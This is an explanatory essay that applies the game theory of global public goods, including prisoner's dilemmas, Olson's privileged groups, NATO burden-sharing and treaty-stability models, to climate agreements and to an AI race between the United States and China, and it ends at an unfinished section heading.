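# How defection by leading states shapes climate and AI outcomes

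## Public goods, defection and the games states play

A global public good is a benefit that reaches every state, whether or not that state helped provide it, and one state's use of it leaves no less for the others. A stable climate is the usual example, and some researchers now count a low risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) as another. Providing such goods requires spending money or giving up some economic growth. Each government would rather enjoy the benefit and let the others provide it, and if enough governments act on that preference, the world ends up with less of the good than all of them wanted. Economists and political scientists analyze this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of their analysis uses a few very simple games, whether the subject is emissions treaties, arms control or AI.

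### Public goods and free riders

A public good is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. Non-rivalry, which the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1954, means that one person's use of the good leaves no less for anyone else. Non-excludability, which Richard Musgrave added five years later, means that people who have not paid cannot be kept from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives national defense as the textbook case of a good with both properties. Fish stocks are hard to fence off, but they are rivalrous because a fish caught by one boat is gone for the next. A film in a cinema is non-rivalrous but excludable, since the audience does not use it up and the cinema can keep people out. People also cannot opt out of a public good. Everyone in a country has the same level of national defense, and everyone on the planet lives with the same global temperature.

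The term "public good" fits the result of AI safety work, a low shared risk, better than it fits the tools used to achieve it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare AI safety with a stable climate and a low risk of world-scale war, because both the harm from unsafe systems and the protection against it would cross borders. But the computing power and specialist staff needed to produce safety are rivalrous and excludable. A technique that makes an AI system more reliable often makes it more capable too, so a government that has one may prefer to keep it from a rival.

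Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry traces the temptation to situations in which each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member gives up more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and no member's choice has much effect on the others. A member can then reason that if the others provide the good, it will have the good anyway, and if they do not, its own share will not produce it. Contributing may mean handing over resources, as with taxes for an army, or holding back, as with limits on pollution. Emission cuts and slow, careful AI development are both ways of holding back.

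Defection is a broader term than free-riding. An actor defects when it benefits itself in a way that makes the joint result worse, for example by emitting more than agreed or by developing AI faster or less safely than agreed. A state that breaks a limit on AI to overpower its neighbor is defecting, but it is not trying to free-ride.

Some joint projects give no one a reason to defect. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021) summarizes a primer by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum that first sorts AI problems by whether individual and collective interests converge. Developers who need a common platform mostly gain by agreeing on one, while developers in a race may each gain from haste that harms everyone. Competition can bring useful systems sooner, and de Neufville and Baum consider a race dangerous only when an actor's interest in winning conflicts with the general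 interest in safety. They also ask whether a good is excludable or rivalrous, and whether the result depends on one actor's effort or on many. Their possible remedies are government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the people involved, and they expect no single remedy to cover all of AI.

### States without a government above them

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign strong enough to punish makes it rational for selfish people to keep the rules. A modern government applies this idea when it fines a polluter. No such power stands over governments, so states can't be regulated in the ordinary sense. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, a term that doesn't imply disorder. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Kenneth Oye (1985) asked when states cooperate despite it. The first explanation he examined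 was payoff structure, meaning how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

Under anarchy, where no outside authority can enforce agreements, an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Such an agreement is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this idea to two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. An equilibrium can be bad for every actor in it and still last, because no actor can escape it alone.

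### Four payoffs, five games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two neighbors, Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station would cost 150. If they split the cost equally, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero.

Game theorists label these four payoffs T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. For Bob, T is 100, R is 25, P is 0 and S is −50. He does better by not paying whether Sally pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). Sally's position is the same, so neither pays and the station never goes on air, although both would have preferred to share the cost.

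This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy for the RAND Corporation, are usually credited with discovering it in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor.

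Ranking the payoffs in a different order produces a different game. Suppose two equal states each decide whether to adopt a measure that costs the adopter 4. Each adoption gives both states a benefit of 1 in deadlock, 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 in harmony. In the stag hunt, each state gets a benefit of 6, but only if both adopt. In chicken, one adoption is enough to give each state a benefit of 6, and if both adopt, they split the cost of 4.

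| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Gain from defecting (T − R) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 3 | Both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Both cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P, both > S | 0 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | Both cooperate; both defect |
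| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | One defects while the other cooperates (either way round) |

If its partner cooperates, a state gets T by defecting and R by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets P by defecting and S by cooperating. Comparing the two payoffs in each case shows the state's best response, and these best responses determine the equilibria. The difference T − R is an actor's gain from defecting when the others cooperate.

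In a harmony game, the measure costs a state 4 and returns 5 to that state, so each state adopts it without a treaty. In a deadlock game, each state would pay 4 and get back only 2 even if both adopted the measure, so both decline and neither regrets it. A prisoner's dilemma arises between these cases, when a measure returns less than its cost to the state that adopts it but more than its cost to the two states combined. A binding agreement would then leave both better off, but each would have a reason to break a non-binding one.

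The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing whatever the other does. The gain from defecting on a cooperating partner is negative, so cooperation fails because of doubt about the partner, not temptation. With the numbers in the table, a state that cooperates gets 2 if its partner does the same and loses 4 if it does not, while a state that defects gets 0 in either case. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if the state thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Two governments that want the same result, but are each only half sure that the other will cooperate, will both defect.

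Chicken differs in that joint defection is the worst outcome for both states. Each would rather give way than let that happen, but would much prefer that the other gave way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses chicken to model brinkmanship. The states fight over who bears the burden of a measure that may well go ahead, and the danger is that they bluff and neither backs down in time.

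Seeing the other player's move first helps players cooperate in a stag hunt, but not in a one-time prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a hunter who sees the partner set out after the stag has every reason to follow. David Hume described a prisoner's dilemma with moves in sequence, in which two farmers' corn ripens a day apart and each would gain from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens later refuses to help first, because a neighbor whose harvest is already in will have no reason to return the favor, and both lose their harvests. Repeated dealings can help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state can respond to a defection in later rounds.

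Most global problems involve more than two states, but the same logic applies. Suppose ten states have 10 units each, and a common project triples whatever they contribute and divides the result equally among all ten. A contribution of 10 then adds 30 to the world's benefit but returns only 3 to the contributor. If all contribute, each ends with 30, and if none does, each keeps 10. A lone defector ends with 37 and a lone contributor with 3. The order is again T > R > P > S, and a state always ends with 7 more units by defecting than by contributing. The problem may be worse with real goods. If each further unit of the good is worth less than the one before, the temptation to defect grows as others cooperate, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brennan and Brooks. Members of a successful treaty would then have more reason to defect.

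These tables reflect assumptions about what governments want, which can be wrong. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars have used them to explain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which draws similar matrices for AI, advises readers to put little weight on the figures beyond their order, and the same advice applies to the figures above.

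### Climate and AI in the same terms

In the climate case, states produce the public good by cutting emissions, and a defector saves the cost of cutting. T is the payoff for a state that burns cheap fuel while others cut. S is the payoff for a state that pays for its own cuts and still lives with the warming that others cause. This description fits states that persist through time better than it fits the people who run them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the old and rich of any generation can pass most of the damage on to the young and to the future poor. Cutting emissions may bring those individuals no benefit, even if everyone else cuts too.

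In the AI case, the public good is a low shared risk, and cooperating means developing AI no faster and no less safely than agreed. States compete over the frontier, the most capable AI systems at a given time. The leading states, those whose individual choices noticeably change the global result, are currently the United States and China. As in the climate case, a defector avoids a cost. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures pays for them and advances at normal speed, while one that ignores them pays nothing and advances faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. But the extra speed also gives the defector a chance to overtake its rival, which a climate defector does not get. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the prize as money, power and control. In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario,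 a defense minister considers a limit on autonomous weapons. If both sides keep the limit, they stay roughly level. If only the rival keeps it, the minister's country gains a decisive advantage in the air, which leaves the rival worse off.

Such a prize can turn the harmony game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if restraint is as safe as before and no more of a burden. In that game, each act of restraint added 5 to both states' payoffs and took 4 from the state that restrained. If a state that defects alone also takes something worth 2 from its rival, T rises from 5 to 7 and S falls from 1 to −1. R stays at 6, and P stays at 0 because two racing states are each as likely to lose the prize as to win it. Defecting alone (T) is now better than mutual restraint (R), and restraining alone (S) is now worse than mutual defection (P).

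States cut or raise emissions through many small decisions over decades, and a government can reverse a bad energy policy, though much of the carbon already emitted stays in the air. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a post on a personal blog, act65 (2025) contrasts this with the most pessimistic picture of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In that picture, the race has a single round and the winner keeps the lead for good. Nobody has shown that a lead would be permanent, but act65 plausibly argues that believing it would be is enough to drive the race, if the decision-makers hold that belief.

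The post adds that anyone can see a fishery failing, while a rival's lead in AI, or its neglect of safety, is largely invisible from outside. This lengthens the detection lag, the time between the start of a defection and when others can see it and respond. One careless actor may also do more harm in AI than in climate. Warming depends on the world's total emissions, so a single defector weakens the common effort in proportion to its size. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that parts of AI safety depend instead on the weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone.

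None of this settles the order of the four payoffs for AI, which the literature disputes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), for example, rejects the prisoner's dilemma in favor of the stag hunt. The order depends heavily on how much risk the racer itself runs, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies with a game. Its single-round payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, a deadlock in which two reckless developers do better than two careful ones. Over the whole race, a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 points each, while a pair that never does can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The careful pair therefore does better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent, even though the unsafe move still has the higher payoff in every round.

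## Why a few large states decide the outcome

The ten states in the earlier example each received a tenth of the benefit, so none of them got back what it put in. Real states are much less equal. A stable climate is worth more in total to a country of a billion people than to a country of a million, and the larger country's emissions usually affect the climate more. Some states gain so much from a public good that they will provide part of it whatever the others do. Some states, often but not always the same ones, control so much of what produces the good that the rest can't supply it without them.

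### Paying alone

The economist Mancur Olson set out the argument about benefits in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a project costs 10 and yields benefits of 40 worldwide, a state that gets 30 percent of the benefit receives 12, so it gains 2 even if it pays for the project alone. A state that gets 5 percent receives only 2, so it would lose 8 by paying alone. Paying alone is worthwhile for any state whose share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the worldwide benefit, here 25 percent, so such a state will pay the whole bill if nobody else does.

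Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. If no member does, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes, he thought the group might or might not provide the good. In a large group, where one member's contribution makes no visible difference, he expected members to contribute only for a separate reward or under threat of a penalty.

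Even a privileged group gets less of the good than it wants. Suppose a second project, also costing 10, would yield 30 worldwide, and a third would yield 20. The world would gain from all three. The state with the 30 percent share would receive 12 from the first project, 9 from the second and 6 from the third, so it funds only the first. It pays the entire cost for 30 percent of the benefit, while the other states share the remaining 28 without paying. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small. The small states need not be acting in bad faith, since paying would leave each of them worse off.

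Olson's condition concerns a state's share of the benefit, which can differ a lot from its power over the result. A low-lying island may value a stable climate more per person than any large country does, but its emission cuts would do almost nothing to slow warming. A large, cold country may cause a lot of warming and expect to suffer less from it. If the states with the most power over the result gain little from improving it, Olson's argument gives no reason to expect them to act.

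### The test in NATO

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to military alliances. If an attack on one ally brings in all the others, deterrence protects every member. When a large ally spends more on its forces, a small ally becomes safer without spending more, so it has less reason to spend. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that alliances devote too few resources to the common purpose and that larger members pay more than their proportional share. They supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations.

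In 1964, NATO's larger members mostly spent a greater share of their national income on defense than its smaller members did, according to the University of Georgia's *International Alliances* course notes. The United States spent 9.0 percent, Britain 7.0 percent and France 6.7 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for Belgium and 3.3 percent for Denmark. Poverty doesn't explain Denmark's low figure, because its income per person was higher than Britain's. Among the twelve largest members, the United States had about 60 percent of the combined income and accounted for about 71 percent of defense spending.

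The fit was far from perfect. Across all fourteen members with armed forces, the rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. Turkey, one of the poorest members, spent 5.8 percent, more than Germany. It bordered the Soviet Union and had its own reasons to keep a large army.

Only some of what defense spending buys is a public good for an alliance. An American nuclear arsenal that deters an attack on any ally comes close to a pure public good. Troops stationed along one country's border mainly protect that country, and an army can also serve purposes unrelated to the alliance. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response," a doctrine that relied more on conventional forces and less on immediate nuclear retaliation. This left members that neglected their own armies more exposed. Todd Sandler and other economists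 studying later decades found that the link between a member's size and its defense burden weakened after the change.

Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden-sharing*, pointed out that the original model rested on four assumptions: defense is a pure public good, allies decide without consulting one another, the alliance produces only one public good, and every ally produces defense equally efficiently. Researchers had focused mostly on the first. If allies agree to divide up the work, or if one contributes foreign aid where another contributes tanks, a small defense budget doesn't prove that a state is free riding.

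The NATO evidence therefore supports Olson's argument best where the good is a nearly pure public good. Climate stability is closer to that case than conventional defense is, so small states will probably be strongly tempted to leave emission cuts to larger ones. But cuts also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, which give even a small state some reason to make them.

### One leader or a small group

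Often no single state has a large enough share to act alone. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many would have to cooperate for the cooperators to benefit even if everyone else defected. He called this minimum *k*. In the ten-state project, each contribution of 10 returns 3 to every state. Three contributors would each get back 9 and lose 1. Four would each get back 12 and gain 2, so *k* is four. The six states that stay out would gain 12 each. A member would also do better by leaving if the other three carried on, since it would then receive 9 without contributing. Whether a treaty would hold together is therefore a separate question from whether the group is worth forming.

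When *k* is one, a single leader is enough. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the world economy needed one stabilizing power to keep its markets open in a slump, continue lending abroad and provide emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War. By 1929, he argued, Britain was no longer able to do it and the United States was unwilling, which was why the depression became so deep and long. Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly world economy depends on one dominant state.

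Duncan Snidal disputed the theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that some of the goods in question are excludable. A dominant state can shut its market to countries that don't contribute, so it may be making small states contribute rather than being exploited by them. Snidal also used Schelling's idea to argue that a small group of states can take over when a leader declines.

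A leading state's decline can bring more states into an effort. In the project that costs 10 and yields 40, suppose the leader's share of the benefit falls from 30 to 20 percent. It would then receive only 8, so it would no longer pay the full cost of 10. A second state with a 15 percent share would receive 6, which brings their combined benefit to 14. If the leader pays 6 and the partner pays 4, each gains 2. When the leader was stronger, the partner got the project for nothing, but now it has to help pay or go without.

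The historical record favors Snidal's view, though not decisively. Kindleberger's case rests heavily on one episode. The postwar trade and monetary institutions survived the fall in the American share of the world economy after the 1950s, which a strict version of hegemonic stability theory would not predict. But the United States remained the largest economy throughout, so those decades don't show what happens without a leader.

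Rivalry between members can make it harder for a small group to cooperate. If each state cares about being ahead of the other as well as about its own gain, a bargain that benefits both may still look like a loss to whichever gains less. Snidal (1991) showed that this concern hinders cooperation most between two states, and less as more states of similar size take part, because each rival then matters less. Two dominant competitors may therefore find it very hard to reach an agreement, even if they can easily identify who has to be part of it.

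### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that for many public goods, unlike those discussed so far, contributions don't simply add up. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so a high wall doesn't help a citizen whose neighbor has a low one. He contrasted this weakest-link case with a best-shot case, such as several anti-missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit saves everyone.

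The table shows three states making efforts of 6, 3 and 1.

| What determines the result | Result at first | If the strongest state adds 2 | If the weakest state adds 2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all efforts | 10 | 12 | 12 | Cutting emissions |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 3 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best single effort | 6 | 8 | 6 | Deflecting an asteroid |

When the outcome depends on the sum of all states' efforts, a given amount of extra effort has the same effect whichever state makes it, and the states with the most to cut matter most. This situation is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by not contributing, even though all would be better off if they all contributed.

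Eradicating a disease requires adequate effort in every country, because one surviving outbreak can spread again. Smallpox persisted in parts of Asia and Africa long after rich countries had eliminated it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. As in a stag hunt, each state's effort is worth making only if the others make theirs. If the weakest state can't afford its part, the richer ones gain by paying for it.

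An asteroid defense needs only one state or coalition that is both able and willing. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett considered this kind of good relatively easy to supply because at least one country is likely to find the effort worthwhile by itself. AI Impacts (2016) explained this reasoning when applying his scheme to AI. If several countries could do the work, they may argue over who pays, which is a game of chicken. Barrett put deliberate cooling of the planet in the same class, but the difficulty there is that one state could go ahead while others objected.

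Barrett added two types. Coordination goods, such as technical standards, only require states to do the same thing, and enforcement is rarely a problem. Mutual-restraint goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, require states not to do something. States don't have to share costs to provide them, but Barrett judged this restraint hard to enforce.

AI combines several of these types. The overall risk can depend heavily on the least careful developer. Suppose three leading developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one does so is about 3 percent. If one becomes reckless and its risk rises to 20 percent, the total rises to about 22 percent. Even if the other two then made their systems perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 20 percent. But when all three run similar risks, each one's caution counts about equally, and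 the total behaves more like a sum.

Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, because once somebody has found a method that works, others can use it without repeating the research. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. AI Impacts expected governments in control of AI development to seriously try to solve the technical problems if they were not racing one another.

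But a discovery reduces the danger only where developers apply it. If one developer finds a technique that halves the risk of any system and all three adopt it, the total in the example falls from 22 percent to about 11. If the reckless developer ignores it, the total is still about 21. So although the best team may determine what is known about safety, most of the remaining risk comes from the least careful leading developer. AI Impacts also placed one part of the problem under mutual restraint, which is that no country should use a superintelligent system to take the benefits for itself. Excellent research by one state does not ensure this restraint, nor does it make other developers adopt safer techniques.

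This makes Olson's argument less reassuring. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group, setting and enforcing safety standards mainly for their own benefit but also benefiting the rest of the world. They add that uncoordinated decisions by individual great powers could still feed a race and undo part of that benefit. A leading state may well fund safety research alone, but it is much less clear that it will slow down alone, because that also gives its rival a chance to pull ahead.

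### Who must agree on emissions

Six economies produced 62 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025: China (29.5 percent), the United States (11.1 percent), India (8.3 percent), the European Union (5.8 percent), Russia (4.8 percent) and Indonesia (2.5 percent). Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) gives these shares, which come from the 2026 report of EDGAR, the European Union's emissions database. China's share of fossil carbon dioxide alone is slightly higher, at 32 percent, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

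If China cut its emissions by 10 percent, world emissions would fall by about 3 percent, more than if Indonesia or Japan stopped emitting altogether. But if China and the United States, the two largest emitters, both cut their emissions to zero, 59 percent of the 2025 total would remain. An effective agreement has to include most of the six largest emitters and eventually many other states, although it can start without most of the world's governments.

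The six may also be a large enough group to gain from acting without the rest. They have 50.1 percent of the world's population. If the benefits of a stable climate were distributed by population, the six would receive about half the benefit of their cuts, so they would gain from acting together whenever a cut's benefit to the world was more than about twice its cost. China acting alone, with roughly 17 percent of the world's people, would need a global benefit of nearly six times the cost. Benefits don't follow population this closely, and some of the six would gain much more than others, but the calculation shows why the six can gain by acting together when none of them would act alone.

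The membership of that group will also change. The Global Carbon Project projected that India's fossil emissions would rise 4.4 percent in 2026, while China's would fall 0.9 percent and America's 1.3 percent. India's consent matters more each year this continues.

### Who must agree on AI

AI computing capacity, the stock of specialized chips used to train and run AI systems, is concentrated in far fewer countries. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China, including chips that China makes itself.

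| | Greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 (Argus Media, from EDGAR) | AI computing capacity added since 2022 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.1% | 72% |
| China | 29.5% | about 10% |
| Both together | 40.6% | about 82% |
| All others | 59.4% | about 18% |

The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total capacity. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out of its ownership totals for China. A country's share of the chips is therefore only a rough measure of the computing power its developers can use.

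A single reckless AI project can be enough to cause a disaster, so the United States cannot remove most of the risk alone, as it could if AI risk worked like emissions. China has only a tenth of the world's chips, but it could still create a serious danger by putting a large part of them into one system. China's restraint likewise cannot make up for a lack of restraint in the United States. An agreement on frontier AI therefore needs both states, and for now it might achieve a great deal with only those two. Whether it would have to include others depends on how much computing power a dangerous system requires, and on how much of the remaining 18 percent of the world's chips any one of them can bring together.

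Chips also give governments a kind of control over AI that they lack over emissions. Many countries have coal, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI expected the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. States that control the chip supply can slow a country that never agreed to slow down, which could reduce the number of countries that must consent. The smuggling estimates suggest that some chips get past these controls, and the controls don't restrain the states that impose them.

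Companies' choices matter as well as governments'. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An American promise of restraint would mean little unless the government could hold these companies, and the developers that rent their machines, to it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good may spread responsibility so widely that it weakens the demands on the few who could act. Those few are unusually easy to identify from the figures on computing power.

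## Why states leave treaties and how penalties can keep them in

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, then the largest emitter, withdrew in 2001, and other countries dropped out once cutting emissions became expensive. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) quotes the economist's explanation from a lecture: "There were no penalties for dropping out." An agreement is easier to negotiate when only a few large states are essential to it, but each of them must still do better by staying in than by leaving.

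Economists have used a simple model since the early 1990s to study whether states stay in a treaty or leave. In its basic version, no treaty can keep more than three members, however many states would gain from one.

### What a state gains by leaving

Suppose N equal states each decide how far to cut their emissions. Economists call these cuts abatement. Every unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, is worth b to each state. A state that abates q units pays c·q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. If Q is the world's total abatement, a state's payoff is

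bQ − c·q²/2.

A state outside the treaty considers only its own benefit, so it abates until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals what that unit is worth to it, b. This gives q = b/c. The k members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group. One more unit is worth kb to the group, so each member abates until cq = kb, which gives q = kb/c. In a treaty of ten, each member abates ten times as much as an outsider, and its total abatement cost is a hundred times as high.

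With abatement in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c, an outsider abates 1 at a cost of 1/2, and a member abates k at a cost of k²/2. The members together abate k² and the outsiders N − k, so a member's payoff is k² + N − k − k²/2. An outsider benefits from the same total abatement but pays only 1/2, so it does better than any member.

A member that leaves reduces its own abatement from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It also loses the benefit of the k − 1 units it no longer abates. The k − 1 states still in the treaty now have one partner fewer to consider, so each of them abates one unit less, which costs the leaver another k − 1. Its gain from leaving is

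(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = k²/2 − 2k + 3/2.

This expression equals (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is negative with two members, zero with three and positive with more. A third state is indifferent between joining a pair and staying out, and economists usually assume that it joins. A fourth would lose 1.5 by joining. The stable treaty therefore has three members, whether there are ten states or 190 and whatever the values of b and c.

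With ten states, the results are as follows.

| Members | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Gain from leaving | Total abatement | World's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – | 10 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 12 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 16 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 22 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 | 30 | 235 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 | 82 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 | 100 | 500 |

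The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published the same ten-state case in different units. When five states cooperate, a state that leaves saves 12 in costs and loses 8 in benefits, a net gain of 4. When all ten cooperate, a state that leaves saves 49.5 and loses 18, a net gain of 31.5. The saving grows with the square of the membership because each new member makes the treaty more demanding for the others, while the loss grows only in proportion to the membership. A more ambitious agreement therefore benefits the world more but also gives each member more to gain by leaving.

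A treaty among all ten states would raise the world's payoff from 95 to 500, but the stable treaty of three raises it only to 143. The stable treaty therefore achieves about 12 percent of the possible improvement. For N states, Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, give this share as 12(N − 2) / [N(N − 1)²]. With 100 states, it is about 0.1 percent.

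In the model, a treaty is easier to sustain when two states control the problem, as the United States and China largely control frontier AI at present. A state that leaves a two-member treaty loses half a unit. But the model omits the benefit of getting ahead of a rival. If that lead were worth more than half a unit, a state would gain by leaving even a two-member treaty.

### Deep treaties and broad treaties

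The best-known version of this analysis is Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He concluded that when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what states would do anyway. He also found that if each further unit of abatement is worth less than the one before, and members commit before outsiders choose, a stable treaty can have any number of members from two to all the countries. But large treaties form mainly where full cooperation would add little to what states do alone.

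Whether a state stays in a treaty depends on how much it would save by leaving and how strongly the remaining members would react. When a treaty has many members, losing one makes little difference to the rest, so they reduce their own efforts only slightly. That small reaction can hold the treaty together if leaving saves little, but not if it saves a lot, which is usually the case when there is much to gain from cooperating.

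The reaction is much stronger in the ten-state project from the earlier sections, where four was the smallest group that gained by contributing. A treaty of four is stable because if one member leaves, the other three stop contributing and the state that left loses its gain of 2. A fifth state would get back 3 of the 10 it contributed, so none joins.

Karp and Simon analyze projects of this kind at different costs. Suppose each of ten states can abate one unit, which is worth 1 to every state. If abating costs 1.5, the stable treaty has two members and brings the world a net benefit of 17 out of a possible 85. If it costs 8.5, the stable treaty has nine members and brings 13.5 out of a possible 15. The small treaty achieves more, even though nearly every state joins the large one. Harstad writes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the economists Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman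 called the wider puzzle the "Paradox of International Agreements," in which environmental treaties are widespread although the theory implies that they should not exist or should not work.

Membership figures fit the trade-off between how much a treaty requires and how many states join. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counted 186 parties to the United Nations climate convention, which contains no specific obligations to cut emissions. Only 38 countries had originally accepted emission ceilings in the Kyoto Protocol. The European and North American convention on air pollution had 48 parties, but only 22 had joined its 1985 protocol requiring a 30 percent cut in sulfur. Each successive ozone agreement was stricter and had fewer members, from 181 for the original protocol to 11 for the 1999 amendment. These figures are weaker evidence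 because governments had had less time to ratify the later amendments.

A shallow treaty that everyone joins can be better than a deep treaty with few members. Suppose all ten states in the basic model agree to abate 2 units each instead of 10. Each receives 18, for a total of 180, compared with 143 under the stable treaty of three. A state that defects while the others comply gains only 0.5, compared with 40.5 if the treaty required 10 units each. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett recommended a broad but shallow treaty for climate change because the total cost of reducing emissions falls as more countries take part. He warned that even when every state has signed, free riding persists in the form of weak commitments.

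This also makes compliance records harder to interpret. Barrett called compliance with international agreements exemplary, but noted that governments may sign only what they would have done anyway. Finus was less impressed with the record and cited more than 300 violations a year of the treaty on trade in endangered species. According to Finus, the few studies of the question had found that treaty obligations were close to what each member preferred to do alone. If so, even perfect compliance would be little evidence of a treaty's value.

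### Threats that hurt the states making them

The basic model has only one round, but governments deal with one another for decades. In the ten-state treaty, nine members could threaten to stop cooperating permanently if the tenth left. The leaver would then get 9.5 in each later round instead of the 50 it gets as a member, so a patient government would stay. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems, which show that the threat of retaliation can sustain full cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if players care enough about the future and expect to keep meeting.

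Carrying out the threat would also hurt the nine remaining states. After the tenth state has left, each of them gets 41.5 a round if the treaty continues without it and 9.5 if the treaty collapses, so each would lose 32 a round by letting it collapse. They would therefore have good reason to renegotiate and keep the smaller treaty, and the tenth state can foresee this.

Barrett's 1994 article included a second model, in which states play the game indefinitely and a threat counts only if they would not want to renegotiate when the time came to carry it out. In this model too, treaties achieve little when many countries are involved. According to *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), full cooperation can fail when threats must meet this condition, even if governments value the future almost as much as the present.

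Barrett (1998) proved in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that only a "small" number of states can cooperate fully, but that number depends on the problem and is not always three. It can be fewer than three for some problems and 200 or more for others. His essay on the international commons adds that the possibility of renegotiation undermines full cooperation only when there are more than two players. Two leading states can thus make credible threats to each other that a large group can't make to one of its members.

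### How far the result depends on the assumptions

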